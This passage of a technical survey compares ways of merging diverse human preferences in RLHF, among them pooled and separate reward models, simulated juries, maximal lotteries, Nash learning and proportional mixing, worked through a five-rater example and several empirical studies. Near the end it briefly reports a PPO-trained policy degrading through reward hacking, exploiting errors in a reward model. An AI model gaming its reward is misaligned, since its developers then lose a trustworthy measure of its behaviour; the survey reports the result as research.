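These experiments avoid the hardest problem with separate reward models, which is that models fitted to people's comparisons have no common scale or zero. Here, every country's score measures the closeness of two distributions, so the scores share both. However, a model predicted each country's views, and no resident judged the trained model's answers. Srewa and colleagues add that the survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy many groups at once.

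### Sixty simulated raters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested whether separate reward models predict each group's choices better than a pooled one. They programmed 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers sorted these into three clusters, trained a simple reward model on each, and tested the models on a quarter of the raters.

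| Preference group | Pooled reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the best pooled result | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The overall gain of 21 points is large, but the pooled model is a weak baseline because it was right less often than a coin toss. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. However, a quarter of the data is only about 80 comparisons per group, so differences of several points between groups can easily arise by chance.

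Gopinadh and colleagues call the group with the best pooled result the majority, although all three groups had 20 raters. The simulated groups were also easy to find, because answer length largely defined them and the clustering used the length of each rater's preferred answers as one of its inputs. Real people may agree about length and disagree about politics, or belong to different groups on different prompts, and nobody knows the correct groups in advance. Gopinadh and colleagues did not combine the three models' scores or train a language model on them, so their results show that separate models can record a disagreement but not how well any rule would settle it.

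## Merge at the level of answers

Averaging the scores of separate reward models requires a common scale, which comparisons do not provide. Output-level merging can work without one. If all of one model's scores became ten times larger, its ranking of the answers, and so its vote, would stay the same.

### The case for merging late

In the running example, three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With one score per answer, either A or B must score higher, and strong optimization makes the policy give that answer almost every time. The other rarely appears, although at least two raters like it best. Two models, one for each ranking, can keep both. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their votes reproduce all three win shares exactly, whereas the pooled fit misses each by about 18 percentage points.

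Keeping both rankings matters most when people never see each other's answers. Five people electing a mayor must accept one winner, but five chatbot users can receive different replies. If three users share one ranking and two share the other, a single reply is the favourite of at most three, while a system that can tell which ranking each user shares can give all five their favourite.

### Simulated juries

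*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that decides whether an online comment is toxic by predicting how a chosen jury would rate it. Its model learns to predict the rating that each person in the dataset would give to any comment. Like a film recommender, it combines information about the text, the person and the groups the person belongs to. A developer fills the jury's seats, usually twelve, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system draws people who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and returns the median jury's verdict, along with how often the juries differed. It can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict.

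Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each of the 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 to 4. When the ratings are reduced to toxic or not toxic, two raters of the same comment disagree 36% of the time. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everybody. A version given only each person's groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. The error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

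Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of those juries. The share of non-White members in the juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters. The juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on divisive comments. The juries and the classifier differ in both the prediction model and the mix of people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing a jury. There is also no independent standard showing that the new verdicts are better.

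Conitzer and colleagues propose following the same principle in language models, with simulated jurors voting on candidate answers. A jury that mirrors the five raters would usually choose A, while one that gives seven of its twelve seats to people who share the minority's ranking would choose B. Because the answer depends on how the developer assigns the seats, Gordon and colleagues urge organizations to publish the composition of their juries.

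### A few reward models whose votes match the raters'

Jury learning needs to know who gave each rating. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the share of raters on each side of a comparison. They train a small set of reward models $r_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to one, and call the set pairwise calibrated if its votes match the raters' win shares. The average squared error must not exceed a small number $\varepsilon$:

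$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')] - P(y \succ y')\Big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

In the running example, the two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have zero error. The best single ranking, A-B-C, is wrong by 0.4 on two of the three pairs, which gives an average squared error of 0.11.

The set can stay small no matter how many raters there are. If developers drew $k$ raters at random and used their rankings as the models, the expected squared error on a pair would be $P(1-P)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 rankings, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Finding a set that matches exactly is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known win shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore add one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, subtract its votes, train the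 next on what remains, and readjust all the weights after each addition.

Tests of the procedure used four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and up to eight reward models built from Llama-3-8B. Sets of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model with all-or-nothing votes could reach. The gains levelled off at about six models.

This is a low bar, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts vote shares. In the running example, the pooled fit's average squared error is about 0.03, well below the 0.11 of the best single ranking. But the pooled fit does not provide a set of coherent viewpoints from which to train different policies. Instead of training those policies, Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed between models.

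A set of models can match raters' votes on every pair of answers without matching the actual groups of raters. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B-A-C and half C-A-B. Two models built from the first two rankings would therefore match the second population's votes exactly, but one of them would favour A, which nobody in that population ranks first.

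Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the trained policies. The system can sample one in proportion to its weight, which in the running example gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. It can choose the policy that best fits the user's stated preference. Or it can query all of them and either show the replies side by side or condense them into one.

### Community models beside a larger one

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the main language model unchanged and adds smaller models that represent communities. Each is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained further on text from one community. The six default models learned from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.

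When a user asks something, every community model writes a comment, and the main model can use the comments in three ways. It can summarize them in a reply that covers a range of reasonable views. It can pick the comment that best fits an attribute the user names, such as a political party, and base its answer on that comment. Or it can compute its answer probabilities given each comment and average them, weighted by community size.

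Summarizing the comments raised the share of relevant values covered in the reply by 27.8% with one main model and 50.3% with another, compared with the strongest alternative. Averaging the answer probabilities reduced the distance between the system's answers and national survey results by 14.9% on average. Adding a model trained on text about Asian culture cut the distance for Asian countries by another 5.2%, and adding one for African culture cut it by 6.7% for African countries. Neither addition required retraining the rest of the system.

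The main model still shapes the reply. On average, the reply reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material from none of them. The community models also learn from what a community writes, such as its newspapers, which may differ from what its members want from a chatbot.

### Voting over whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) treats complete policies as the candidates in an election. Each person's reward function gives every policy a value, but the method uses only each person's ranking of the policies.

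A policy can mix answers in any proportion, so there are infinitely many policies, and the method measures their volume instead of counting them. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of all possible policies, by volume, that the person likes less. The policy's Borda total is the sum of these fractions across people.

For one prompt with three answers, the possible policies form a triangle with A, B and C at the corners. Suppose the three A-raters value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other two raters value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Always answering B is better than 90% of the triangle for each A-rater and better than all the rest for each of the other two. Adding these shares across the five raters gives 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 1 = 4.7, against 3 for always answering A. A mixture of 93% B and 7% A does slightly better, at 4.72. If the A-raters value B at only 0.1, always answering B totals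 2.3, and the highest-scoring policy is a mixture of 60% B and 40% A, at 3.39. The vote therefore reflects how strongly people feel relative to their own best and worst answers, and nobody gains influence by scoring on a larger scale.

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt the proportional veto core, a rule under which any 40% of the people can rule out 40% of the policies. The two raters who rank A last could use this rule to exclude a policy that always answers A. In the paper's experiments, which compared policies by fairness, quantile fairness was the most appealing rule. It selects a policy that every person ranks above as large a share of the alternatives as possible.

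These methods need each person's reward function, and they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. That suits decision problems with a limited number of actions. A language model has far too many possible answers, so these methods would first need a short list of candidates.

### Choosing the mixture from win shares

Maximal lotteries and Nash learning don't need a model of any individual rater. Like the pooled fit, they combine everyone's comparisons and lose the information about who made which pick. But they choose the distribution of answers directly, while the pooled fit scores each answer.

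The margin of one answer over another is $M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$. A maximal lottery is a distribution $p$ that no other distribution $q$ beats on average:

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} p(y)\,M(y,y')\,q(y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

A maximal lottery is a strategy in a two-player game. Each player chooses a probability distribution over answers. In each round, one answer is drawn from each distribution, and a randomly chosen rater picks the better one. The player whose answer is picked wins the round. A maximal lottery wins at least half the rounds, on average, against any opponent.

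In the running example, A's margin is 0.2 over each rival and B's margin over C is 1. Always answering A beats every other strategy on average, so the maximal lottery gives A 100% of the time. Always answering A wins 54% of rounds against a mixture of the raters' favourites (60% A and 40% B), if ties count as half.

The lottery gives more than one answer a chance when the majority preferences form a cycle. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the lottery picks each answer a third of the time. When the margins are unequal, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the margins are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. B then gets 50%, and A and C get 25% each.

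Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the rule on these same preferences, with colours in place of answers. They asked a small Gemma model for its favourite colour and trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another with a method that approximates the lottery, both on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The RLHF copy almost always gave the colour for B, and the other copy almost always gave the colour for A. When the researchers removed the third colour, the RLHF copy switched to the colour for A. When the preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method gave each colour about 33% of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

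*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same game to training a language model. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a random rater prefers one answer to another. The policy then learns to beat a blend of its current version and the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the game's equilibrium when every answer has its own adjustable probability. They also test versions for neural networks on summarizing texts.

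Like RLHF, Nash learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. Each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta s(y)}$, where $s(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to an answer from the equilibrium policy.

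The penalty can change which answer the policy gives most often. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, then at $\beta = 1$ the policy gives B 37% of the time, A 36% and C 27%. At $\beta = 10$ it gives A 64%, B 31% and C 5%, and at $\beta = 100$ it almost always gives A. Under a heavy penalty, the opponent stays close to the starting model, so the policy gains most from answers with a high Borda score, which is their average win share against typical replies. Developers who want the majority's choice have to let the policy move far enough from the starting model.

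Under the assumptions of Gölz and colleagues, maximal lotteries have a better guarantee on average benefit than the Borda winner. Their proof for the Borda winner uses an upper limit on how often one answer can beat another, given the average utility of each. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any answer, including the best one, so this limit alone implies that the best answer's average utility is at most $K$ times the lottery's. The factor for the Borda winner is $K^2$. At a decisiveness of $\eta = 5$, the two factors are 2.53 and 6.42. Halpern and colleagues add in their survey that the guarantee still holds with the penalty, for any starting model, when the lottery is compared with policies that move no further from that model. As with Borda, there is no bound if raters always pick the answer they like better.

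Duplicate answers cause less trouble here than in the pooled fit. Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to that answer and its copies. According to the survey, however, near-copies can still change the lottery, no matter how similar they are.

### Mixing in proportion to the raters

A maximal lottery can leave out an answer that 49% of raters like best. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to make each answer appear roughly as often as raters rank it first, using only pooled win shares.

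Their method starts from an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an answer first picks it in every comparison, so the share of such people cannot exceed the answer's lowest win share. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_i$ and set the policy to

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the running example, A's lowest win share is 0.6, B's is 0.4 and C's is 0. The policy gives A 60% and B 40%, which is exactly the mixture of the raters' favourites, although the method has no record of which rater made which pick.

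It is not always this accurate. When half the raters rank the answers A-B-C and half C-B-A, every limit is 0.5, and the policy gives each answer a third of the time, including B, which nobody ranks first. No method that uses only win shares can avoid such errors in every case, because different sets of favourites can produce the same shares.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, which would give a Condorcet winner 100%. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable compromise that multiplies each limit by $e^{\beta u_i}$, where $\beta$ sets how sharply the policy favours answers with high limits. This $\beta$ is separate from the penalty on leaving the starting model. In the running example, A's share rises from 60% to 80% at $\beta = 5$ and to 92% at $\beta = 10$.

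The compromise was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film that RLHF would choose beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time. The proportional policy won 60% of the time, but on average over 50 runs it gave every group's favourite at least 49% of the probability that the group's size called for. RLHF and Nash learning scored zero on this measure because they gave some groups' favourites no probability.

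The results for a small Qwen language model were less clear. In the table, the win rate is against the original model. Proportionality is how often the model gives a group's favourite answer divided by the group's size, taken for the group where this ratio is lowest. A perfectly proportional model would score 1.

| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional method | Proportionality, DPO |
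|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours, simulated raters | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| General prompts, groups by expertise | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| General prompts, groups by style | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Even in the colour test, where the researchers could read the probabilities directly, at least one group's favourite appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. In the other two tests, GPT-4.1 judged which group each reply suited, which Kim and colleagues say added noise.

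### The costs of keeping several models

A set of eight reward models takes eight training runs, and each policy takes another. Sampling or matching uses only one policy per request, so most of the extra resources go to training and storage. Showing or combining several answers takes more computation, because every model has to respond. Feng and colleagues consider the overhead acceptable, since their six community models have 42 billion parameters in total, compared with hundreds of billions in a main model.

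Thin data is a harder problem, because most raters judge too few answers to train a separate model for each of them. Jury learning fills the gaps with the ratings of similar people, which works on average but can attribute other people's opinions to someone from a small group. Gordon and colleagues warn that misrepresenting minority views can do substantial harm, and their interface rejects juries that ask for more members of a group than the data contains. They also note a privacy risk, since assembling a diverse jury may require personal information such as sexual orientation. Pairwise calibration needs no personal information, but it needs several raters per comparison, which most preference datasets lack.

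Users may also object to inconsistency. If a system samples A 60% of the time and B 40%, two people who ask the same question get different answers 48% of the time, and so does one person who asks twice. If users resemble the five raters, sampling also gives fewer of them their favourite answer, 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) compared with 60% if the system always answers A. Sampling makes more sense for stories or brainstorming, where people value variety across many replies.

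Matching each user to one policy avoids both problems, provided the system knows enough about the user. But it can reinforce the views people already hold. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small number of policies partly because a few shared viewpoints leave less room for echo chambers than a separate model for every user.

### Answers that a mixture should never give

If 1% of raters prefer a dangerous medical recommendation, a proportional system that answers a million such questions will give it about 10,000 times. A maximal lottery never chooses it if the other 99% rank it last.

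Halpern and colleagues address extreme views by removing outliers. They call a reward model an outlier if it disagrees with randomly chosen raters more than $f$ times as often as the best possible single model does, plus a margin that depends on the calibration error. They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(f-1)$ of the total weight, for any $f$ of at least 2, and that removing them worsens calibration by a limited amount.

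The guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. In the least divided of the four datasets, the majority choice had 84% support on average, so even the best single model would disagree with a random rater about 16% of the time. At $f = 3$, a model would have to disagree more than 48% of the time to count as an outlier, and outliers could still hold half the weight. How often a model disagrees with people is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is, since a model can agree with most people on almost everything and still recommend a lethal dose.

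A safer design filters out unacceptable answers before mixing the rest, but the developers must agree on which answers are unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often better than a mixture for highly contested or sensitive questions.

### Several answers at once, or one that people share

The system can avoid a random choice by showing A and B together. Each of the five raters then sees their favourite, and anyone who asks the same question gets the same reply. But long lists take time to read, and a system that has to act, for example by booking a trip, must still choose one option.

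A consensus statement merges people's views in the text itself. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Participants wrote down their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and rated statements that the model drafted for their group. A reward model learned to predict each person's ratings. The system then drafted several statements, predicted every member's rating of each, and chose the one with the best combined predicted rating.

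More than 70% of the time, participants preferred these statements to those from models that had only been given instructions, and more than 65% of the time they preferred them to the best opinion written by a person. Unlike a vote over A, B and C, the method can find a compromise that was not among the original answers. But the last step still combines different people's predicted ratings, so the developers again have to choose between the average, the worst-off member and the rules in between. The result also depends on whose views are included. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement.

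## Does the level change what the model learns?

The same five raters have led to a model that answers A, a model that answers B, and a system that gives each answer some of the time. When developers merge the judgments might matter in itself, or only because merging at that stage throws information away. If lost information is the whole explanation, developers can merge early without harm, as long as they keep the right numbers.

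### What the pooled loss depends on

Suppose raters compare answers $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times, and a share $P_{ij}$ of those picks favours $i$. Every pick for $i$ adds the same amount to the Bradley-Terry loss, so the picks can be added up pair by pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\Big[-P_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) - (1-P_{ij})\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big]$$

The only information about the raters in the formula is the win share and the number of comparisons for each pair. Developers can therefore replace all the picks for a pair with one record, using the win share as a soft label and the number of picks as a weight. The loss is then the same as with the separate picks at every setting of the reward model's parameters. This does not require freely adjustable scores, so it also holds for neural networks, for fits with a penalty on large scores, and for DPO.

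Leaving out the weights can change the winner. Suppose all five raters in the running example compare A with B and A with C, but only one compares B with C and picks B. The win shares are the same as before, so unweighted soft labels still put B ahead of A by 0.31. Pooling the eleven picks puts A ahead by 0.12, because B's clear win over C now comes from a single pick. Soft labels with weights of 5, 5 and 1 give the same result as pooling. Neither choice is a mistake, because weighted labels count every judgment equally and unweighted labels count every pair equally. A milder version of this effect can arise in datasets such as HelpSteer3, where pairs have between three and five raters.

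Two identical losses give training the same goal but can still lead to different models, because a network sees the data in small batches and may settle on different solutions. In image-classifier tests by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, sampled votes and soft labels gave the same calibration error, 0.019, when each image had many votes (majority labels gave 0.082), but individual votes did better when there were few. On small datasets, the choice between equivalent losses can therefore affect the result.

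Majority labels change the aim itself, because no later step can recover the shares they discard.

### Moving the same rule to another stage

Soft labels and the pooled fit apply one rule, averaging the picks, at two different stages. Averaging rewards also has an equivalent at another stage. If developers train one policy per group on that group's reward $r_k$, each policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\beta r_k}$. Multiplying these policies together, each raised to the power of its group's weight $w_k$, gives

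$$\prod_k \pi_k(y)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta \sum_k w_k r_k(y)}$$

Averaging the rewards first and training once gives exactly this policy. The same property of geometric means makes AIJ and AIP agree in the analytic hierarchy process.

Adding the policies' probabilities gives a different result from multiplying them, even though both methods merge the same two models at the output level. In the running example, A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to the three A-raters and 0, 1 and 0.5 to the other two. At $\beta = 5$, with a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, multiplying the two policies gives A 15% of the time and B 83%. Adding them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives A 37% and B 59%.

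The equivalence is hard to use with long answers. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and multiplying two models' next-token probabilities does not generally give the same distribution as multiplying their probabilities for whole answers. So developers who want the averaged reward usually have a practical reason to average before training the policy, even though merging afterward gives the same result in theory.

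The methods differ more clearly in the information they need than in their level. Majority labels use only the winner of each pair. Soft labels, the pooled fit, maximal lotteries, Nash learning and pairwise calibration use the win shares. The Dawid-Skene method, separate reward models and simulated juries need to know who made each judgment. So an input-level method can need more detailed records than an output-level one. A developer who keeps only weighted soft labels can still compute a maximal lottery, but can't fit a reward model for each rater.

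### Where the levels agree

When all raters rank the answers the same way, every method puts the same answer first. Each win share is 0 or 1, so majority labels and soft labels are identical, and the separate models all learn the same ranking. When each pair has only one rater, majority labels are identical to the raw picks. Xiao and colleagues' theorem about Condorcet winners is based on this case.

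Raters may also share one set of preferences but choose with some randomness. Suppose they all value A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1 and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. With enough choices, the pooled fit and each separate reward model recover these scores, so the average and the worst-off rule give them too. Majority labels recover the order but not the gaps between scores, and a maximal lottery always picks A.

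The proportional rule of Kim and colleagues differs from the others even in this case. A's lowest win share is 0.73, B's is 0.27 and C's is 0.12, so the rule chooses A 65% of the time, B 24% and C 11%, although everybody likes A best. Win shares alone do not show whether a rater picked carelessly or has a different favourite.

With only two answers, majority labels and the pooled fit always favour the same answer and differ only in how strongly. Averaged rewards can favour the other answer if a minority feels strongly enough. With three or more answers, the majority's choice and the Borda winner can differ, and so can the models trained on them.

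### Five raters, side by side

The table shows each method's result for the running example when training optimizes the reward as strongly as possible. Averaging rewards has two rows because the winner depends on values that the rankings do not contain.

| Method | What it uses | Answer given | Chance that a rater gets their favourite | Chance that a rater gets their last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
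| Majority labels | Winner of each pair | A | 60% | 40% |
| Pooled fit, or weighted soft labels | Win shares | B | 40% | 0% |
| Averaged rewards, if A-raters value B at 0.9 | Each group's values | B | 40% | 0% |
| Averaged rewards, if A-raters value B at 0.1 | Each group's values | A | 60% | 40% |
| Mixture of two models | Each group's ranking and size | A 60%, B 40% | 52% | 24% |
| Maximal lottery | Win shares | A | 60% | 40% |

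The level of the merge does not determine the result here. Majority labels merge at the input level and the maximal lottery merges at the output level, but both give A. Soft labels are in form an input-level merge, and they give B, as does the process-level pooled fit. The pooled fit and the maximal lottery start from the same win shares and still give different results, so the rule matters even when two methods use the same information.

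They differ further when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the maximal lottery gives B the highest probability. Majority labels give all three answers the same score, because each wins one comparison. The pooled fit ranks C first, with a Borda total of 1.1 against 1.0 for B and 0.9 for A.

### Five ways of preparing the same ratings

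These calculations assume ideal training. Early empirical work looked at the labels themselves. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2024) found that safety labels from a diverse group of people contradicted one another and that the usual merging methods did not remove the contradictions. Merging also erased differences between people who combine several social characteristics.

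Ali and colleagues went on to train language models on the five-point ratings that their 1,095 raters had given. Of the 27,375 ratings, 5,475 were about toxicity, and these covered 1,761 answers. Ali and colleagues turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets:

- all the individual ratings;
- the average rating of each answer, rounded to the nearest point on the scale;
- the most frequent rating, with ties broken at random;
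- one rater's rating;
- only the answers on which all raters gave the same rating.

They trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set, using DPO on pairs of better-rated and worse-rated answers. GPT-4o mini then scored their answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the untrained models, combined across all seven. The number of labels is calculated from the study's totals and is an upper limit on what each training set could draw on.

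| Training set | Toxicity labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous answers. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that removing it by merging ratings weakens alignment.

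Training set size could also explain these results. The complete set has three times as many labels as the merged sets and about twenty times as many as the unanimous set, and a model usually changes more when it trains on more examples. The poor result for unanimous answers may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of unanimity.

Neither the size of the dataset nor preserved disagreement can explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting. Both methods leave one label per answer, and averaging also hides disagreement, since an average of 3 can come from two ratings of 3 or from a 1 and a 5. Averaging still achieved 95% of the effect of the complete set, and Ali and colleagues describe averaging and the complete set as comparable.

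A more likely reason is that majority voting works badly on a five-point scale with about three raters. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the procedure picks one of the ratings at random. Two raters who differ always produce a tie. So majority voting in this study often amounted to choosing a random rater, and the two results are close, at −0.158 and −0.146. The average uses all three ratings. The finding does not carry over directly to pairwise comparisons, where an odd number of raters always produces a majority.

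Ali and colleagues also tried rating scales with fewer points while keeping every rater. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version still did better than majority voting on the full scale, but it dropped neutral ratings and so had less data.

A less toxic model doesn't necessarily reflect its raters' judgments better. Men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, so a model that reflected both groups might be more toxic than one that followed the stricter group. A model could also lower its toxicity score by giving evasive answers that raters would find unhelpful. Ali and colleagues compared the five training sets only on toxicity and on a test of general knowledge, where the differences varied from model to model without a clear pattern. Nobody asked the raters, or people like them, to judge what the trained models wrote.

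The scoring also adds some doubt. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini's scoring 85% of the time on average across toxicity and emotional awareness. That level of agreement is reasonable for measuring a large change such as −0.242, but less reassuring for a gap of 0.013 between two methods.

The merging rule still seems to matter compared with other choices. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, less than half the difference in toxicity between keeping all ratings and majority voting. Replacing DPO with another training algorithm, GRPO, made a larger difference than the choice of raters or merging rule. When the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO and by 0.020 with GRPO.

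### When better merging rules pay off

The results for averaging suggest that merging rules matter more when ratings are detailed. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* tests this. Thirty-nine people in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers took the answers of up to 20 of them and tried to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The other used a model trained on past questions.

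When answers were reduced to two options, the trained model was hardly better. On a five-point scale it needed about 44% fewer people to match the average, and on an 11-point scale about 54% fewer.

Averaging estimates what share of the population would give a positive rating by counting the positive ratings in the sample, so it discards the strength of each rating. Three ratings of +1 and three ratings of +5 both count as three positives, although the second set is stronger evidence that other people will also be positive. A trained model can use that difference, which two-option answers don't record.

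For ordinary preference data, in which each rater picks one of two answers, this favours the plain win share over more elaborate input-level rules. The case is stronger for elaborate rules that use graded data, such as HelpSteer3's scores from −3 to 3. The evidence comes from one small group answering survey questions, and the trained model needs past questions with many answers each, which most projects do not have. But the study has one advantage over Ali and colleagues' study, which is that it measures success by how well the merged judgments predict other people's.

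### Soft labels and majority labels in reward models

Training one copy of a reward model on soft labels and another on majority labels isolates the effect of the information that majority voting discards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using four datasets whose raters often disagree. The table gives their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two of the datasets. RewardBench and PPE-P are public tests of whether a reward model prefers the right answer. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better.

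| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Neither kind of label consistently led to higher accuracy, but majority labels gave worse-calibrated probabilities on PPE-P both times. They also produced larger gaps between the scores of competing answers, as the theory predicts.

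Fang and colleagues then used the reward models in best-of-N selection and in PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, and soft and majority labels performed about equally well. In PPO, the size of the score gaps also matters. The language model trained with majority labels soon got worse, which they attribute to reward hacking, meaning that it exploited errors in the reward model. Larger gaps have the same effect as a larger $\beta$, so a developer might avoid part of the problem by lowering $\beta$. A stronger reward model judged the replies in both tests, so these results also provide little evidence of what the original raters would think.

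*ResponseRank (2025)* used the level of agreement among raters as a soft label in the Bradley-Terry loss and found only small, statistically insignificant effects, even after 30 training runs. It concludes that soft labels can be hard to use effectively.

### What classifiers add

Researchers have compared more ways of merging judgments for classifiers than for chatbots, because classifiers are cheaper to train. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts that three raters each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained BERT, a small language model, in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 raters. The last version classifies a new post by averaging the probabilities it predicts for each rater, so it merges at the output level.

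| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, posts with unanimous raters | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence when wrong on posts disputed between hate speech and offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same for all three versions, but their confidence differed widely. On posts that some raters labeled hate speech and others labeled offensive, the model trained on majority labels was on average 71% sure of its wrong answers, while the version with separate outputs was about 50% sure. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the training method recovers the information that majority voting discards, and that the solution is to change how raters label posts, for example by using a graded scale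 of harm.

Their accuracy figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so a model that correctly learned a minority view would lose accuracy on the disputed posts. Averaging the 106 outputs also merges the raters' judgments again just before the model answers, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test a simulated jury, because HateXplain has no information about who the raters were.

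In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They sorted raters into clusters, usually three, based on how often each pair agreed. Each cluster's majority label became a separate training target, and the final prediction was a vote among the clusters' outputs. The method therefore merges judgments both before training and at the output. It needs far fewer models than training one per rater would, and it reduces the problem of raters who contributed few judgments. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 raters supplied 46% of the judgments and another only 4%.

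The version with one shared network and a separate output per cluster did better than majority labels on average. Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts rare labels as much as common ones, rose from 42.7 to 54.1 for sentiment, from 45.1 to 49.2 for emotion and from 61.2 to 73.9 for hate speech.

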